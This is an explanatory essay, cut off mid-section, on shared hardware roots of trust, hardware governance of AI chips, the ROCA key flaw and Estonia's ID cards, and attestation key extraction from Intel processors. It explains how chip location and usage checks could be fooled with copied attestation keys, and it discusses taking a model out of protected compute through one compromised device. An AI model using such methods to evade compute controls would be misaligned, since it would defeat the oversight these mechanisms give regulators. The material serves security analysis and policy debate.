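# The fragility of a single hardware root of trust shared by every device

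## How devices come to trust a shared key

A hardware root of trust is the hardware, code and keys that a device trusts without checking, and on which all its other checks depend. Phones, laptops, bank cards, game consoles and the processors in AI data centres commonly have one. It lets a device tell genuine software from forged software at startup, when nothing else is running that could help. Makers often build the same root into every unit of a model, and sometimes into several generations of a product, because guarding one key is much easier than guarding a separate key for each device.

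Sharing one key is convenient, but whoever steals it, breaks it or gains lawful control of it can decide what every device accepts. This risk has become more pressing since researchers and legislators began proposing that governments use this mechanism to enforce rules on AI.

### From power-on to a signed statement

Public-key cryptography uses pairs of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Working out the private key from the public one should take more computation than any attacker can perform. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256, and changing a single letter of the file produces an unrelated fingerprint. To sign a piece of firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs a chip), the maker computes its hash and combines that hash with the private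 key to produce a signature. A device recomputes the hash and uses the public key to check the signature against it. The check fails if anyone has altered the firmware or signed it with a different key. The device needs no secret for this, only the right public key, so the maker has to prevent anyone from replacing that key.

Makers get a device to trust a shared key by storing the key where nobody can overwrite it. When the device powers on, its processor runs the boot ROM, a short program built into the silicon at the factory. This program is stored in mask ROM, which neither the maker nor an attacker can change later. The boot ROM then reads a bank of fuses, microscopic elements that the factory can blow to change a 0 permanently to a 1. These fuses hold the maker's public key or, more often, a hash of it, since a hash needs only 256 fuses instead of the 2,048 or more that a key for the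 widely used RSA signature scheme would need.

Next the boot ROM loads the first piece of firmware from ordinary flash memory, together with a public key and a signature. It hashes the key, compares the result with the hash stored in the fuses, and uses the key to check the signature. If both checks pass, the firmware runs and checks the next program in the same way, and so on through the bootloader to the core of the operating system. If any check fails, the device halts or enters a recovery mode. This procedure is called secure boot, and the sequence of checks, none of which covers the boot ROM itself, is called a chain of trust. Many devices also keep a version counter in fuses so that they can refuse old firmware that has a valid signature but contains flaws known to attackers.

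Secure boot protects the device's own start-up. A bank, an employer or a regulator at the other end of a network still has no way of knowing what the device is running, and attestation exists to supply that knowledge. As each program loads, the device updates a running record by the rule

new record = hash(old record, hash of the program).

Each value in the record depends on all the earlier ones, so a malicious program that loads late cannot erase the trace of what loaded before it. To check the record, a remote party sends the device a random number. The device signs that number and the record with its attestation key, a private key that is supposed never to leave the hardware. The random number shows that the answer is not a replay of an old one. The remote party checks the signature, follows a chain of certificates (signed statements that a public key belongs to a named device or firm)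 up to the maker's root, and compares the record with a list of software it accepts.

Product literature often blurs the differences between three components that do this work. A Trusted Platform Module, a small chip or firmware component in most modern PCs, stores keys, keeps the running record and signs it, but does not stop bad software from loading. A security processor is a separate small computer inside or beside the main chip, with its own memory and firmware. It protects keys and, in many designs, checks the first firmware before the main processor can start. Apple's Secure Enclave and AMD's Secure Processor are examples. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor meant to protect code and data even from the machine's owner. It isolates or encrypts a program's memory, so a customer renting a server can check an attestation and then send data that the server's operator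 should be unable to read.

### What a stolen key is worth

These systems use three kinds of key. A signing key is used to make devices accept firmware or software as genuine. An attestation key signs statements about what a device is and what it is running. An authorisation key lets an authority permit a device to run or order it to stop. Signing and authorisation keys stay with an organisation, in a vault or a guarded server, so a thief has to attack that organisation to get them. Attestation keys are stored in the devices themselves, so anyone who buys a device can try to extract its key in a laboratory.

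The damage also depends on how many devices share the secret. Some manufacturers store a class key, a secret shared by every device of a model or family, because giving each device its own key complicates production.

| What the attacker holds | What it allows | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| One device's attestation key | False statements in that device's name about its identity, software or location | One identity, which many machines can borrow until someone notices the duplicates; the maker can revoke that key alone |
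| A class key | Posing as any device of the family, or reading whatever the shared secret protects | The whole family; revoking the key shuts out honest owners too |
| A maker's root key | Malicious firmware that devices accept, or certificates for devices that never existed, depending on the key's power | Every device or remote party that relies on that root; makers may be unable to replace a key held in fuses |

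Revocation here means telling devices or remote parties to stop trusting a key they used to accept. The bottom row needs some qualification, because a thief with a stolen signing key still has to deliver the forged firmware through an update server, a network flaw or physical access to the machine. A stolen attestation root changes nothing inside the devices, but it lets the thief deceive people who rely on the devices' statements, which for a regulator may be just as bad.

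### Rules enforced through chips

Hardware-enabled governance is the idea that AI chips should help prove or enforce compliance with rules on their use. Most proposals draw on four mechanisms, each of which relies on one of the key powers above.

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a random number and times the reply, which is signed with the chip's attestation key. Signals in optical fibre cover roughly 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond came from no more than about 100 kilometres away. The timing locates the key rather than the chip, so an owner who had extracted the key could leave a copy on a cheap computer near the server and ship the chip abroad.

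Usage reports also depend on attestation, because the chip signs a statement about the work it has done, such as how much computation went into training a model. Operating licences need an authorisation key. These licences are signed permissions that expire, and a governed chip stops or slows down without one. Rules built into the chip's firmware, such as a ban on joining clusters above a certain size, are only as safe as the firmware signing key, because anyone who can sign new firmware can write new rules.

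*Secure, Governable Chips* is the best-known early statement of the idea. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote the report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which published it in January 2024. They argued that commercial chips already contained much of the necessary technology, but that chipmakers would have to harden it before anyone relied on it against a determined state. The report is now mainly of historical interest, as the starting point for more detailed designs.

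The fullest of these appeared in April 2025, in a three-part study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called FlexHEG, which places each AI chip and its memory in a sealed enclosure with an additional chip, the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, can read everything that passes in or out, and encrypts and signs data. Many devices can therefore combine their records into a single statement, for example that a training run used less than a given amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount or the method.

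If someone tampers with the enclosure, a detection circuit wipes the secrets inside, including the private key that signs the device's statements. Optionally, it also blows many fuses on the AI chip, permanently disabling it. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The guarantee processor can just verify claims, or its firmware can enforce a set of rules. The chip's owner, a quorum of states, or someone in between might have the power to change those rules. To keep devices current, Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor block the chip unless it installs a firmware update at regular intervals, for example every three months. This is sensible security practice, but it also gives the holder of the signing key much of the power of an authorisation key. If that organisation stopped issuing updates,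 by choice or because it had lost the key, the chips would stop working.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant of the design is feasible, but they concede that early versions may have to compromise on security. In a companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect existing commercial security designs to fall short in many cases, because chip makers rush products to market and buyers are poorly placed to judge their security. They also doubt that the first enclosures would withstand an attacker with unrestricted access. They therefore propose a chip registry, random on-site inspections, factory oversight, and detailed testing of a sample of finished devices.

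Aarne and Petrie calculate that if inspectors examine one device in a thousand, and would recognise sabotage, the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 sabotaged units is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. For ten sabotaged units, the same formula gives about 1 per cent. Sampling at this rate is adequate against someone who needs a large illicit cluster, and Aarne and Petrie add other layers of defence, such as randomly allocating chips to customers. It offers much less protection against someone who wants to take a powerful model out of the protected system, which by their account may require only one compromised device.

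### Data centres or every device

Nearly all such proposals cover only AI chips for data centres. Even the "comprehensive" deployment that Aarne and Petrie discuss would cover all new data-centre AI chips but not phones, laptops or home computers. Consumer graphics processors (GPUs) are the hard case, because people buy them for games but they also run AI models well. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that Nvidia's leading gaming GPUs are not dramatically weaker for AI than its data-centre products, and are arguably better value. They still think governments could likely exempt gaming GPUs.

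They consider it unlikely that anyone will ever train a very powerful model, by the standards of its day, across large numbers of home computers, so a violator would have to gather consumer GPUs into clusters. There are probably too few consumer GPUs for that, and the larger the share one buyer took, the more visible the purchases would become. States and large companies would also run a high risk of being discovered by inspectors and intelligence agencies. Small malicious groups could still get enough consumer hardware to run a model or adjust it by further training, but they would need a powerful model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and a functioning FlexHEG system would keep those locked up.

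Aarne and Petrie argue that even if they are wrong and small amounts of computation do prove dangerous, nobody could practically recall the GPUs already in people's homes. Restrictions on new ones would therefore do little to hamper malicious users, while burdening trade and everyone else's access to computing. The exemption would still require governments to make some effort to stop stockpiling and to limit how useful consumer chips are for large-scale work, perhaps through a small tax on high-bandwidth networking or on the ability to run arbitrary software.

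Aarne and Petrie do not argue for covering every device, but they concede much of the case for it. Exempting home devices depends heavily on model weights staying secret. Once a developer publishes the weights or a thief copies them, controls in data centres cannot recall them, and the hardware that matters is whatever people have at home. Better algorithms also reduce the computation that a given capability requires. Aarne and Petrie answer that the same advances help those with the most computing power, who will stay ahead and can build defences. That is a fair answer for frontier capabilities, but a weaker one for any capability that is dangerous at a fixed level and hard to defend against, because the danger then depends on when home machines reach that level. The impossibility of recalling old GPUs can also be a reason to start early, because each year without controls adds to the number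 of GPUs that lack them.

The case for universal coverage lacks a way to protect the keys. A registry and random inspections are plausible for data-centre chips because a fairly small number of companies hold most of them in a limited number of large buildings. Inspectors could not check phones and laptops in private homes this way. Every owner of a governed device would have unlimited time to attack it in private, and a class key would need to withstand attacks from all of them. An error would also do more damage. A fault in a root confined to AI data centres could halt a great deal of AI work or free it from control, but the same fault in a root shared by every device would also affect payment terminals, hospital equipment and telephones.

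### The Chip Security Act

A much more modest measure, the Chip Security Act, is close to becoming law in the United States. It is meant to reveal whether exported AI chips have been smuggled to places such as China, and it does not set up any system for switching chips off.

Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025. The Senate text published by the U.S. Congress would have directed the Commerce Department to require location verification within 180 days of enactment. A House committee later approved a rewritten version 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled Nvidia's representatives saying in technical discussions that of course they could do it, according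 to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which retells an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

In June 2026, Huizenga (2026) offered a version of the measure, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, as an addition to the House's annual defence bill. This version differs greatly from FlexHEG. It would give Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. Timed location checks would qualify, but so would periodic audits at the customer's site or periodic attestations by a reliable company, neither of which needs a key in the chip. The text does not direct Commerce to require location hardware that would mean physical changes to a chip, to cover chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres,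 or to apply the rules inside the United States.

The same list of exclusions covers mechanisms that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A geofencing mechanism stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. The text does not direct Commerce to require such mechanisms, but it does not prohibit Commerce from doing so. Commerce could also require stronger mechanisms after a further assessment, due within two years of enactment.

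Some critics want the Act to be stricter. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects that the committee's March 2026 version does not require "periodic" inspections to be random, which gives a smuggler time to move chips before the auditors arrive, and that it might not make the stronger mechanisms compulsory until about four years after enactment. Both objections also apply to the June amendment, which has the same wording on inspections and the same outer deadlines.

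By early December 2026 the Act was being added to the defence bill but was not yet law. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, had reported the move to attach it and two other export-control measures in July. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico. His was the last approval the package needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. On 4 December the bill's final text was still awaited, and its wording on chips may differ from the June amendment.

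Nvidia has acted ahead of the statute. Faisal reports that on 30 November the company announced it will require its foreign specialist AI cloud customers to run Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia program that can track processors for American government audits.

### How a shared root fails

A root of trust can be weak from the day it is made. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how Infineon's security chips generated keys. It allowed outsiders to compute private keys from public ones, and it affected Estonia's national identity cards. Even when the keys are sound, someone with physical access can sometimes extract an attestation key from a chip. A design error, sometimes in boot code that no update can alter, can expose a whole family of processors. Attackers can also steal the master key from the manufacturer. A certificate authority, an organisation that certifies that a public key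 belongs to a named website, firm or device, can certify the wrong party. Algorithms also age, and when one is broken, devices with the old key in their fuses may have no way to switch to a new one.

Some failures involve no forged signature. A supplier can sign and send out an update that breaks the machines it was supposed to protect. A manufacturer, a state or an intruder with valid credentials can disable devices on purpose. The control system itself can also break or become unreachable. Each device must then either keep running (failing open) or stop (failing closed), and under a shared root the designers make that choice for all devices at once.

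## The ROCA flaw in Infineon chips and Estonia's ID cards

The German company Infineon is one of the three largest makers of secure chips, the small processors that hold private keys in identity cards, login tokens and laptops. From at least 2012, many of its chips carried a software library that generated weak RSA keys. This flaw is called ROCA, after "Return of Coppersmith's Attack". At the most common key length, computing a private key from the public one cost about $20,000 on average. Estonia suspended the digital certificates of about 760,000 identity cards in November 2017 because of the flaw.

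### A shortcut to large primes

An RSA key pair is built from two large random primes, p and q. Their product, N, is part of the public key, and anyone who can factor N into p and q can compute the private key. In a 2048-bit key, each prime is about 1024 bits long. The key pair is secure only if nobody can guess the primes the device generated.

The usual way to find a prime is to pick a random number of the right size, test whether it is prime, and start again if it is not. This takes many attempts, which is slow on a smart card. Many of the failures are numbers divisible by 3, 5, 7 or some other small prime, so a designer can save time by building candidates that no small prime divides. Infineon's library did this. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, worked out the form of every prime it produced:

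p = k·M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

Here "mod M" means the remainder after division by M, which is fixed for each key size. For a 2048-bit key, M is the product of all primes up to 701. The device chooses only k and a at random. A power of 65537 shares no factor with M, and adding multiples of M does not change that, so no candidate is divisible by any of those primes. But the powers of 65537 produce only a small fraction of the remainders that a prime could have when divided by M.

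Suppose, as a small example, that M were only 11 × 37 = 407. A sound generator could produce primes with any of the 360 remainders that share no factor with 407. The powers of 65537 leave only six remainders when divided by 407 (1, 10, 100, 186, 232 and 285). With a = 3 and k = 1, the formula gives 186 + 407 = 593. With a = 1 and k = 3, it gives 10 + 1,221 = 1,231. Both are prime, so the device publishes N = 593 × 1,231 = 729,983. The smaller factor of N cannot exceed its square root, about 854. There are 147 primes up to that limit but only 14 numbers of Infineon's form, and seven of those can be ruled out because they are even.

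An outsider can also recognise a weak key from N alone. The product of two powers of 65537 is another power of 65537, so N must leave one of the same six remainders. Dividing 729,983 by 407 leaves 232, which is one of the six. A properly made key would have a 1 in 60 chance of doing the same. With the real M, the chance of a false match is about 1 in 2¹⁵⁴ for a 512-bit key and smaller still for longer ones. Nemec and colleagues found that the test flagged all of three million keys from Infineon's library and none of a million from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. The test takes microseconds per key, so attackers and defenders can both easily search a large public directory for weak keys.

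Nemec and colleagues found that a similar method of building primes for smart cards, which Marc Joye and Pascal Paillier published in 2006, does not share the weakness. Joye and Paillier's method draws a fresh random value where Infineon's library always used the constant 65537.

### What it cost to break a key

In a real 512-bit key, each prime has 256 bits, but Infineon's formula leaves only 99 bits of choice, 37 in k and 62 in a. That still gives 2⁹⁹ possibilities, far too many to try one by one.

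The attack therefore relies on a method that the mathematician Don Coppersmith published in 1996. If someone knows half the bits of a prime factor of N, the method computes the rest. The known half gives an equation for the unknown half, but the equation holds only up to multiples of the hidden prime, and nobody can solve it in that form. The method builds many related equations with the same solution and combines them so that the numbers become small. Once the result is smaller than the hidden prime, it cannot be a non-zero multiple of that prime, so it must be zero. That leaves an ordinary equation, which a computer can solve easily.

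An attacker can thus guess the remainder that p leaves on division by M, run the method, and check whether it yields a factor of N. For a 2048-bit key there are about 2²⁵⁵ possible remainders, far too many to try. But each remainder gives about 971 bits of information about a 1,024-bit prime, and Coppersmith's method needs only 512. Nemec and colleagues realised that they could drop many of the small primes from M and still have enough bits. In the toy example, dropping 11 from M leaves 37, which reduces the possible remainders from six to three. For a 2048-bit key, a well-chosen smaller M cuts the work to about 21 billion guesses, each taking a fifth of a second.

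| Key length | Longest time on one processor core | Highest price on rented machines | Electricity alone, on the attacker's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1.93 hours | $0.06 | $0.002 |
| 1024 bits | 97 days | $76 | $1.78 |
| 2048 bits | 141 years | $40,305 | $944 |

The average key takes half as much work, and the work can be split neatly among machines. CERT-EU's *UPDATE RSA Key Generation Prone to Factorization Attack* (2017), an advisory from the security team of the EU's institutions, gives a maximum of 17 days for a 2048-bit key on 1,000 rented machines, and 45 minutes for a 1024-bit key. Nemec and colleagues broke randomly chosen 512-bit and 1024-bit keys in practice. For 2048-bit keys they extrapolated, after confirming the method on 24 keys chosen from 137,000 because they needed the fewest guesses.

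Longer keys were not always safer, because M grows in steps as keys lengthen. A 1280-bit key was harder to break than a 2048-bit one, and a 3072-bit key was much harder to break than a 4096-bit one, although breaking either of the latter two was impractical.

The researchers announced the flaw on 16 October 2017 but withheld their method for two weeks to give people time to replace keys. *Reconstructing ROCA* (Bernstein and Lange, 2017) reports that this delay achieved little. Bernstein and Lange worked out the main ideas within a day, using the announcement and the free tool for testing keys. Within a week of part-time work, they had an attack 5 to 25 per cent faster than the original. CERT-EU wrote that an improvement of more than tenfold might be possible in some cases. That is far more than Bernstein and Lange reported for their own code, though they also expected further gains.

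### Where the weak keys turned up

In *ROCA*, their public notice of the flaw, Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) reported about 760,000 confirmed weak keys and thought the true number might be a hundred or a thousand times higher. Their paper puts the number of affected devices at tens of millions or more. Estonia's government later spoke of at least a billion chips. Nobody has a reliable count, because other companies built Infineon's chips into their own products, and some did so without using the faulty library.

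Nemec and colleagues looked for weak keys wherever they could obtain public keys. Of 41 laptop models, 10 had a Trusted Platform Module that generated weak keys. Public directories of keys for encrypted email held 2,892 weak keys, of which 956 were short enough to break, and many of these apparently came from the YubiKey 4, a popular login token. They found 447 among the keys of software developers on GitHub, some belonging to people who could change code that many other projects depend on. They found only 15 distinct weak keys in more than 100 million website certificates, nearly all with names linked to industrial control systems. They found none in 13 payment cards or among the certificate authorities that browsers trust, where a weak key would have let an attacker forge certificates for other people's websites.

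The laptop result matters most for a shared root of trust. The manufacturer permanently installs an endorsement key in each Trusted Platform Module to show that the module is genuine. Extracting such a key usually takes laboratory work, but ROCA let an attacker compute it from the public key. The attacker could then generate new keys on any computer and pass them off as the genuine module's. The module's attestation keys were open to the same attack.

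### Certificates that covered the flaw

Infineon's chips had passed testing under FIPS 140-2, the American government's standard for cryptographic modules, and Common Criteria, an international scheme in which accredited laboratories examine a product and a national agency certifies it. Infineon said that the German agency, BSI, had certified the prime-generating function and that nobody had found a mathematical weakness during certification.

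The researchers found the flaw without the library's source code, by generating large numbers of keys on Infineon cards, exporting them and analyzing them statistically. Several of the researchers had already published signs of non-randomness in Infineon's keys in August 2016. Bernstein and Lange guess that serious attackers noticed the pattern years earlier and quietly exploited it. They offer no direct evidence, but the guess is reasonable given how visible the pattern was.

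Nemec and colleagues put much of the blame on secrecy. Infineon supplied the library only in compiled form, even for certification, and the Common Criteria process awards extra points for implementations that are hard for attackers to obtain. Secrecy can keep weaker attackers away, but it also makes honest researchers slower to discover a flaw, while manufacturers ship more devices that contain it. Bernstein and Lange ask whether BSI ever requested a justification for the unusual algorithm, or received a faulty one and accepted it.

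A later flaw in another part of Infineon's cryptographic software suggests that access to the source code would not have been enough. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) attacked signatures based on elliptic curves, a newer kind of public-key cryptography. For each signature, the chip picks a secret random number and computes its modular inverse. In Infineon's code, the time this took depended on the number. Roche held an electromagnetic probe near the chip, measured the tiny timing differences, and recovered first the random number and then the private key.

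EUCLEAK is much less dangerous than ROCA for most owners. The attacker has to obtain the device, open its case and record its electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes, and then needs about a day of computing to recover one key. But the flaw was just as widely shared. Roche found it in a YubiKey 5 and in Infineon's newer Trusted Platform Modules, and believes it affects every Infineon security chip running the company's own library. Most of those chips cannot be updated once they are in use.

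The flaw had gone undetected for 14 years and through about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations, even though, Roche notes, the laboratories see the source code in such evaluations. If each evaluation had an independent 5 per cent chance of revealing the flaw, the chance that all 80 would miss it would be 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2 per cent. Either the chance was much lower than 5 per cent, or the evaluations were not independent and the evaluators shared a blind spot. In both cases, a long list of certificates for the same library is much weaker evidence of security than it appears.

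Checks on the manufacture of Estonia's cards had a similar weakness. In *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, Parsovs (2020) studied the cards' public certificates and found that the manufacturer had generated some private keys outside the chip, against the security requirements. In several cases it had put the same private key into different people's cards, which let them impersonate each other. Airika Harrik reported in an article on Parsovs's doctoral thesis that security auditors failed to notice the practice for five years. Parsovs described the security certification of the card platforms as "just a formality". Margus Arm of the Estonian Information System Authority replied that an audit checks whether a process meets its requirements and cannot find a fault in the requirements themselves. That is a fair defence of the auditors, but it means a regulator cannot treat a clean audit as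 evidence that keys are sound.

### Estonia in 2017

Estonia has about 1.3 million people, and close to 5,000 public and private services accept its identity card for logging in or signing documents. Holders can also use it to vote online. Estonia began issuing cards with the weak chips in October 2014. Nemec and colleagues sampled 130,152 citizens and found that 55 per cent had weak keys. Among 4,414 e-residents, foreigners to whom Estonia issues a digital identity, every key was weak.

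The researchers found the flaw at the end of January 2017, told Infineon on 1 February, and agreed to keep it from the public for eight months. The Estonian state heard about it only on 30 August, from the researchers, according to an official statement reproduced in *Security Flaw in Estonian National ID Card* by the security specialist Bruce Schneier. Infineon had known for almost seven months by then. In its official review of the affair, *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), the Estonian Information System Authority acknowledges that both the vendors and the international warning systems failed to alert the country. It explains that governments designed those systems for attacks that had already done damage, and that they worked poorly for a weakness nobody was known to have used.

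In September the police closed the public directory of card keys to make it harder for attackers to collect keys to attack, but this could not protect keys that someone had already downloaded. Banks, shops and state agencies kept accepting the cards, and the election committee kept online voting for the local elections in October, according to the e-Governance Academy, an Estonian organisation that advises on digital government.

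Officials argued that large-scale vote forgery was inconceivable because it would cost too much. Bernstein and Lange traced this claim to an estimate of €80,000 per card, or €60 billion for all 750,000, and replied that the real costs were thousands of times lower. A technical review, anarc.at's *ROCA*, estimated that forging 30,000 votes would cost €30 million to €60 million, partly by assuming that dedicated hardware would make the attack ten times cheaper. At the researchers' own average of about $20,000 a key, breaking 30,000 keys on rented machines would have cost some $600 million. An attacker with their own machines would have paid only about $14 million for electricity, but would have needed roughly two million processor cores running for a year. Officials were right that mass forgery would be demanding, but they were wrong to quote the price of breaking every card. Breaking 30,000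 might be enough to swing an election, and a thief could sign a contract in a company director's name by breaking only that director's card.

When the researchers made the flaw public on 16 October, the police still saw no reason to suspend certificates. They planned to start updating cards in November, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card*. The full paper came out on 30 October. On 2 November the government announced that it would suspend the affected certificates at midnight the following day, each until its holder updated the card. Officials reported no evidence that anyone had misused a card.

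Suspension was bearable because Estonia could repair the cards instead of printing new ones for everyone, which would have taken a long time. ROCA affected only RSA key generation, and the same chip could also generate sound elliptic-curve keys. Cardholders could renew their certificates online from any computer with a card reader. Engineers still had to build and test the renewal software, and service providers had to check that their systems would accept the new keys, which took from September to November. *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, by the Estonian technology company Cybernetica, explains why the state did not simply switch off all the cards: some services accepted nothing else, and hurried substitutes would probably have been less secure. The Estonian Information System Authority concedes that the country would have suffered much more if the card's firmware had not contained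 several cryptographic libraries.

Slovakia also issued cards with weak 2048-bit keys, and the digital signatures they make can replace handwritten ones in dealings with the state. The Estonian authority lists Slovakia among ten other places whose identity documents contained the flawed chips. According to the authority, other countries revoked their affected certificates, while Estonia could suspend its own and was the only one with a remote renewal system. A state can lift a suspension, but revocation is permanent, so the holder needs a new certificate. This comparison is Estonia's own and favours Estonia, and independent evidence is scarce, partly because other governments said so little. A former Estonian president complained publicly about their silence, according to ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president* (2017).

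In 2012 Estonian authorities discovered an earlier flaw, in the chip of every ID card issued in 2011, and decided to hide the details from the public. Harrik reports that Arm said an attacker needed to have the card in hand to exploit this flaw, so a careful owner was not in danger. Parsovs counters that the details remain secret long after the repair, and that similar incidents have recurred because nobody investigated the earlier ones properly.

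### Separate keys from a single generator

Estonia meant each card to have its own keys, which normally limits the damage from a stolen key to one person. Separate keys did not protect against ROCA, because the same faulty library had generated them for hundreds of thousands of cards. In effect, all the cards shared one secret, the formula for the primes, until someone examined enough keys to work it out.

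ROCA weakened every RSA key that Infineon's library generated, even though Infineon's random number generators worked properly, because the flaw was in the shared algorithm. An earlier failure in Taiwan came from defective random number generators in some citizens' cards. In 2013, Bernstein, Lange and colleagues examined a database of 3.2 million keys from Taiwanese citizens' cards and recovered only about 200 private keys.

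Nemec and colleagues suggest using two or more independent generators for each key, so that one faulty implementation could not compromise the key. Parsovs proposed a scheme in 2014 in which the card's manufacturer and its holder each contribute half of a longer key before the card's first use. Most such schemes require changes to the software and protocols around the card, and some are too slow for a smart card. According to Arm, Estonia has been reluctant to alter production partly because every change also affects the people who use the cards.

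The same problem could arise with AI chips that sign reports about their own location or use. If one library generated all their attestation keys and had a flaw like ROCA, an attacker could compute the keys from the chips' public certificates and forge reports for any of them, without breaching any tamper-proof enclosure. Inspecting the hardware would not reveal the flaw, because every chip would match its maker's design.

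The authority would then have to do what Estonia did and stop accepting the keys. Suspension was the right remedy in November 2017, but it also caused the main documented disruption, since there is no sign that an attacker ever used the flaw. It shut people out of digital services until they renewed. Estonia could tolerate this because about 550,000 cards with an older chip still worked, as did Mobile-ID, a separate system that runs on phones. If every governed chip had the same kind of key and no second algorithm, the authority would have to either accept reports that an attacker might have forged or cut off every honest owner.

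## Attestation failures in Intel, AMD and Nvidia hardware

ROCA let an attacker compute a private key without touching the device, but attestation keys in server processors have usually leaked when someone who controls the machine extracts them. Researchers extracted keys from Intel processors in 2018, 2020 and autumn 2025, the last time with equipment costing less than $1,000. In 2026 two researchers extracted one from an older AMD server processor using only software. None of this work extracted a key from an Nvidia GPU, but the 2025 research showed how to pass Nvidia's attestation without one.

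### How a remote party decides to trust a machine

Suppose a hospital wants to run patient records through an AI model on a rented server without letting the server's operator read them. The server has an Nvidia GPU running in Confidential Computing mode and an Intel processor with TDX, a trusted execution environment that protects a whole virtual machine. Before the hospital sends any data, its software, called the verifier, has to check what system it is connected to.

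On an Intel processor, attestation starts with a measurement, a hash of the virtual machine's initial contents and settings. The processor puts the measurement into a report, together with the verifier's random number and its own firmware version. A small Intel program, running in a protected area of the processor, signs the report with the machine's attestation key. Intel calls the signed report a quote.

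A chain of certificates then gives the verifier a reason to trust the key, according to Safeheron, a digital-asset security company. Intel's root authority certifies two intermediate authorities, which issue a certificate for a provisioning certification key in each machine. That key certifies the attestation key.

Finally, the verifier checks the signatures, the random number and the measurement, looks for revoked certificates, and compares the firmware version with Intel's current list. A machine with all the required security fixes gets the status "UpToDate". If everything matches, the verifier sends the key that decrypts the records.

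The GPU has its own attestation chain. Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU at manufacture and does not expose it to software. On the earlier Hopper generation, according to *EnclaveX* (2026), the verifier follows the GPU's certificates, reads which driver and firmware versions it reports, and fetches Nvidia's reference values for those versions. But a GPU in this mode must be paired with a suitable processor, which *C8s* (2026) calls the "attestation trust anchor". If the processor's report is false, the verifier has little reason to believe that the GPU's report came from the same machine.

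Attestation assumes that only genuine hardware can use the attestation key. Someone who has copied the key can write any measurement and firmware version into a report, add the verifier's random number, and sign it, and the report will pass every check. They can do this on any computer, without the original processor, as often as they like until the maker revokes the key.

### Foreshadow, SGAxe and Intel's group signatures

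Intel's first widely used trusted execution environment was SGX, which protects part of a program in an area called an enclave. In 2018 *Foreshadow*, by Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, exploited the way Intel processors run instructions ahead of time, before checking whether the program may see the data. The attack extracted keys from Intel's own enclaves, and the team used them to forge attestation responses. In 2020 another group's attack, SGAxe, exploited a related processor flaw and also leaked the keys needed to forge SGX attestations, according to *Risk Analysis of Intel SGX and Other TEEs*. Intel was able to stop both attacks by correcting the underlying behaviour with microcode (updatable instructions inside the processor) and issuing new keys to machines that had installed the fix.

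Intel's group signature scheme at the time, EPID, made a single leak unusually damaging. Van Bulck and colleagues wrote that the keys they extracted "affect millions of devices", although they had not broken into that many. Each processor in a large group had its own private key, but a single public key verified all of the group's signatures. A verifier could tell that some member of the group had signed, but not which one, or whether two signatures came from the same processor.

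Intel chose this design for privacy. SGX was in ordinary PCs, and with normal signatures, websites could have used the attestation key to track a person from one service to another. But the design also meant that if someone used one stolen key to impersonate 10,000 machines, verifiers saw 10,000 valid signatures and no sign that they came from the same key.

Intel had two ways to revoke a single member of a group. If the stolen key became public, Intel could add it to a list so that verifiers could recognise its signatures. If Intel had only a suspicious signature, it could require every other processor to prove that it had not produced that signature. Neither method worked if the thief kept the key secret and did nothing to make its signatures look suspicious. As a last resort, Intel could revoke the whole group, including every honest owner in it.

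Servers in data centres have much less need for anonymity, so Intel moved them to the per-machine certificates described above. A verifier can now see that two reports came from the same machine, and Intel can revoke one certificate without affecting the rest. This makes a leaked key easier to contain but does not prevent leaks. Anjuna, which sells software for these environments, wrote after Foreshadow that it used ordinary certificates for most customers because they did not need anonymity. A regulator of AI chips would not want anonymity, since it has to know which chip is reporting.

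### WireTap and TEE.fail

On 30 September 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap, an attack on SGX in servers with DDR4, the older of the two common memory types. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the researchers built a device from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000, placed it between the processor and a memory module, and extracted the machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. Intel's attestation system had rated the machine as fully trusted.

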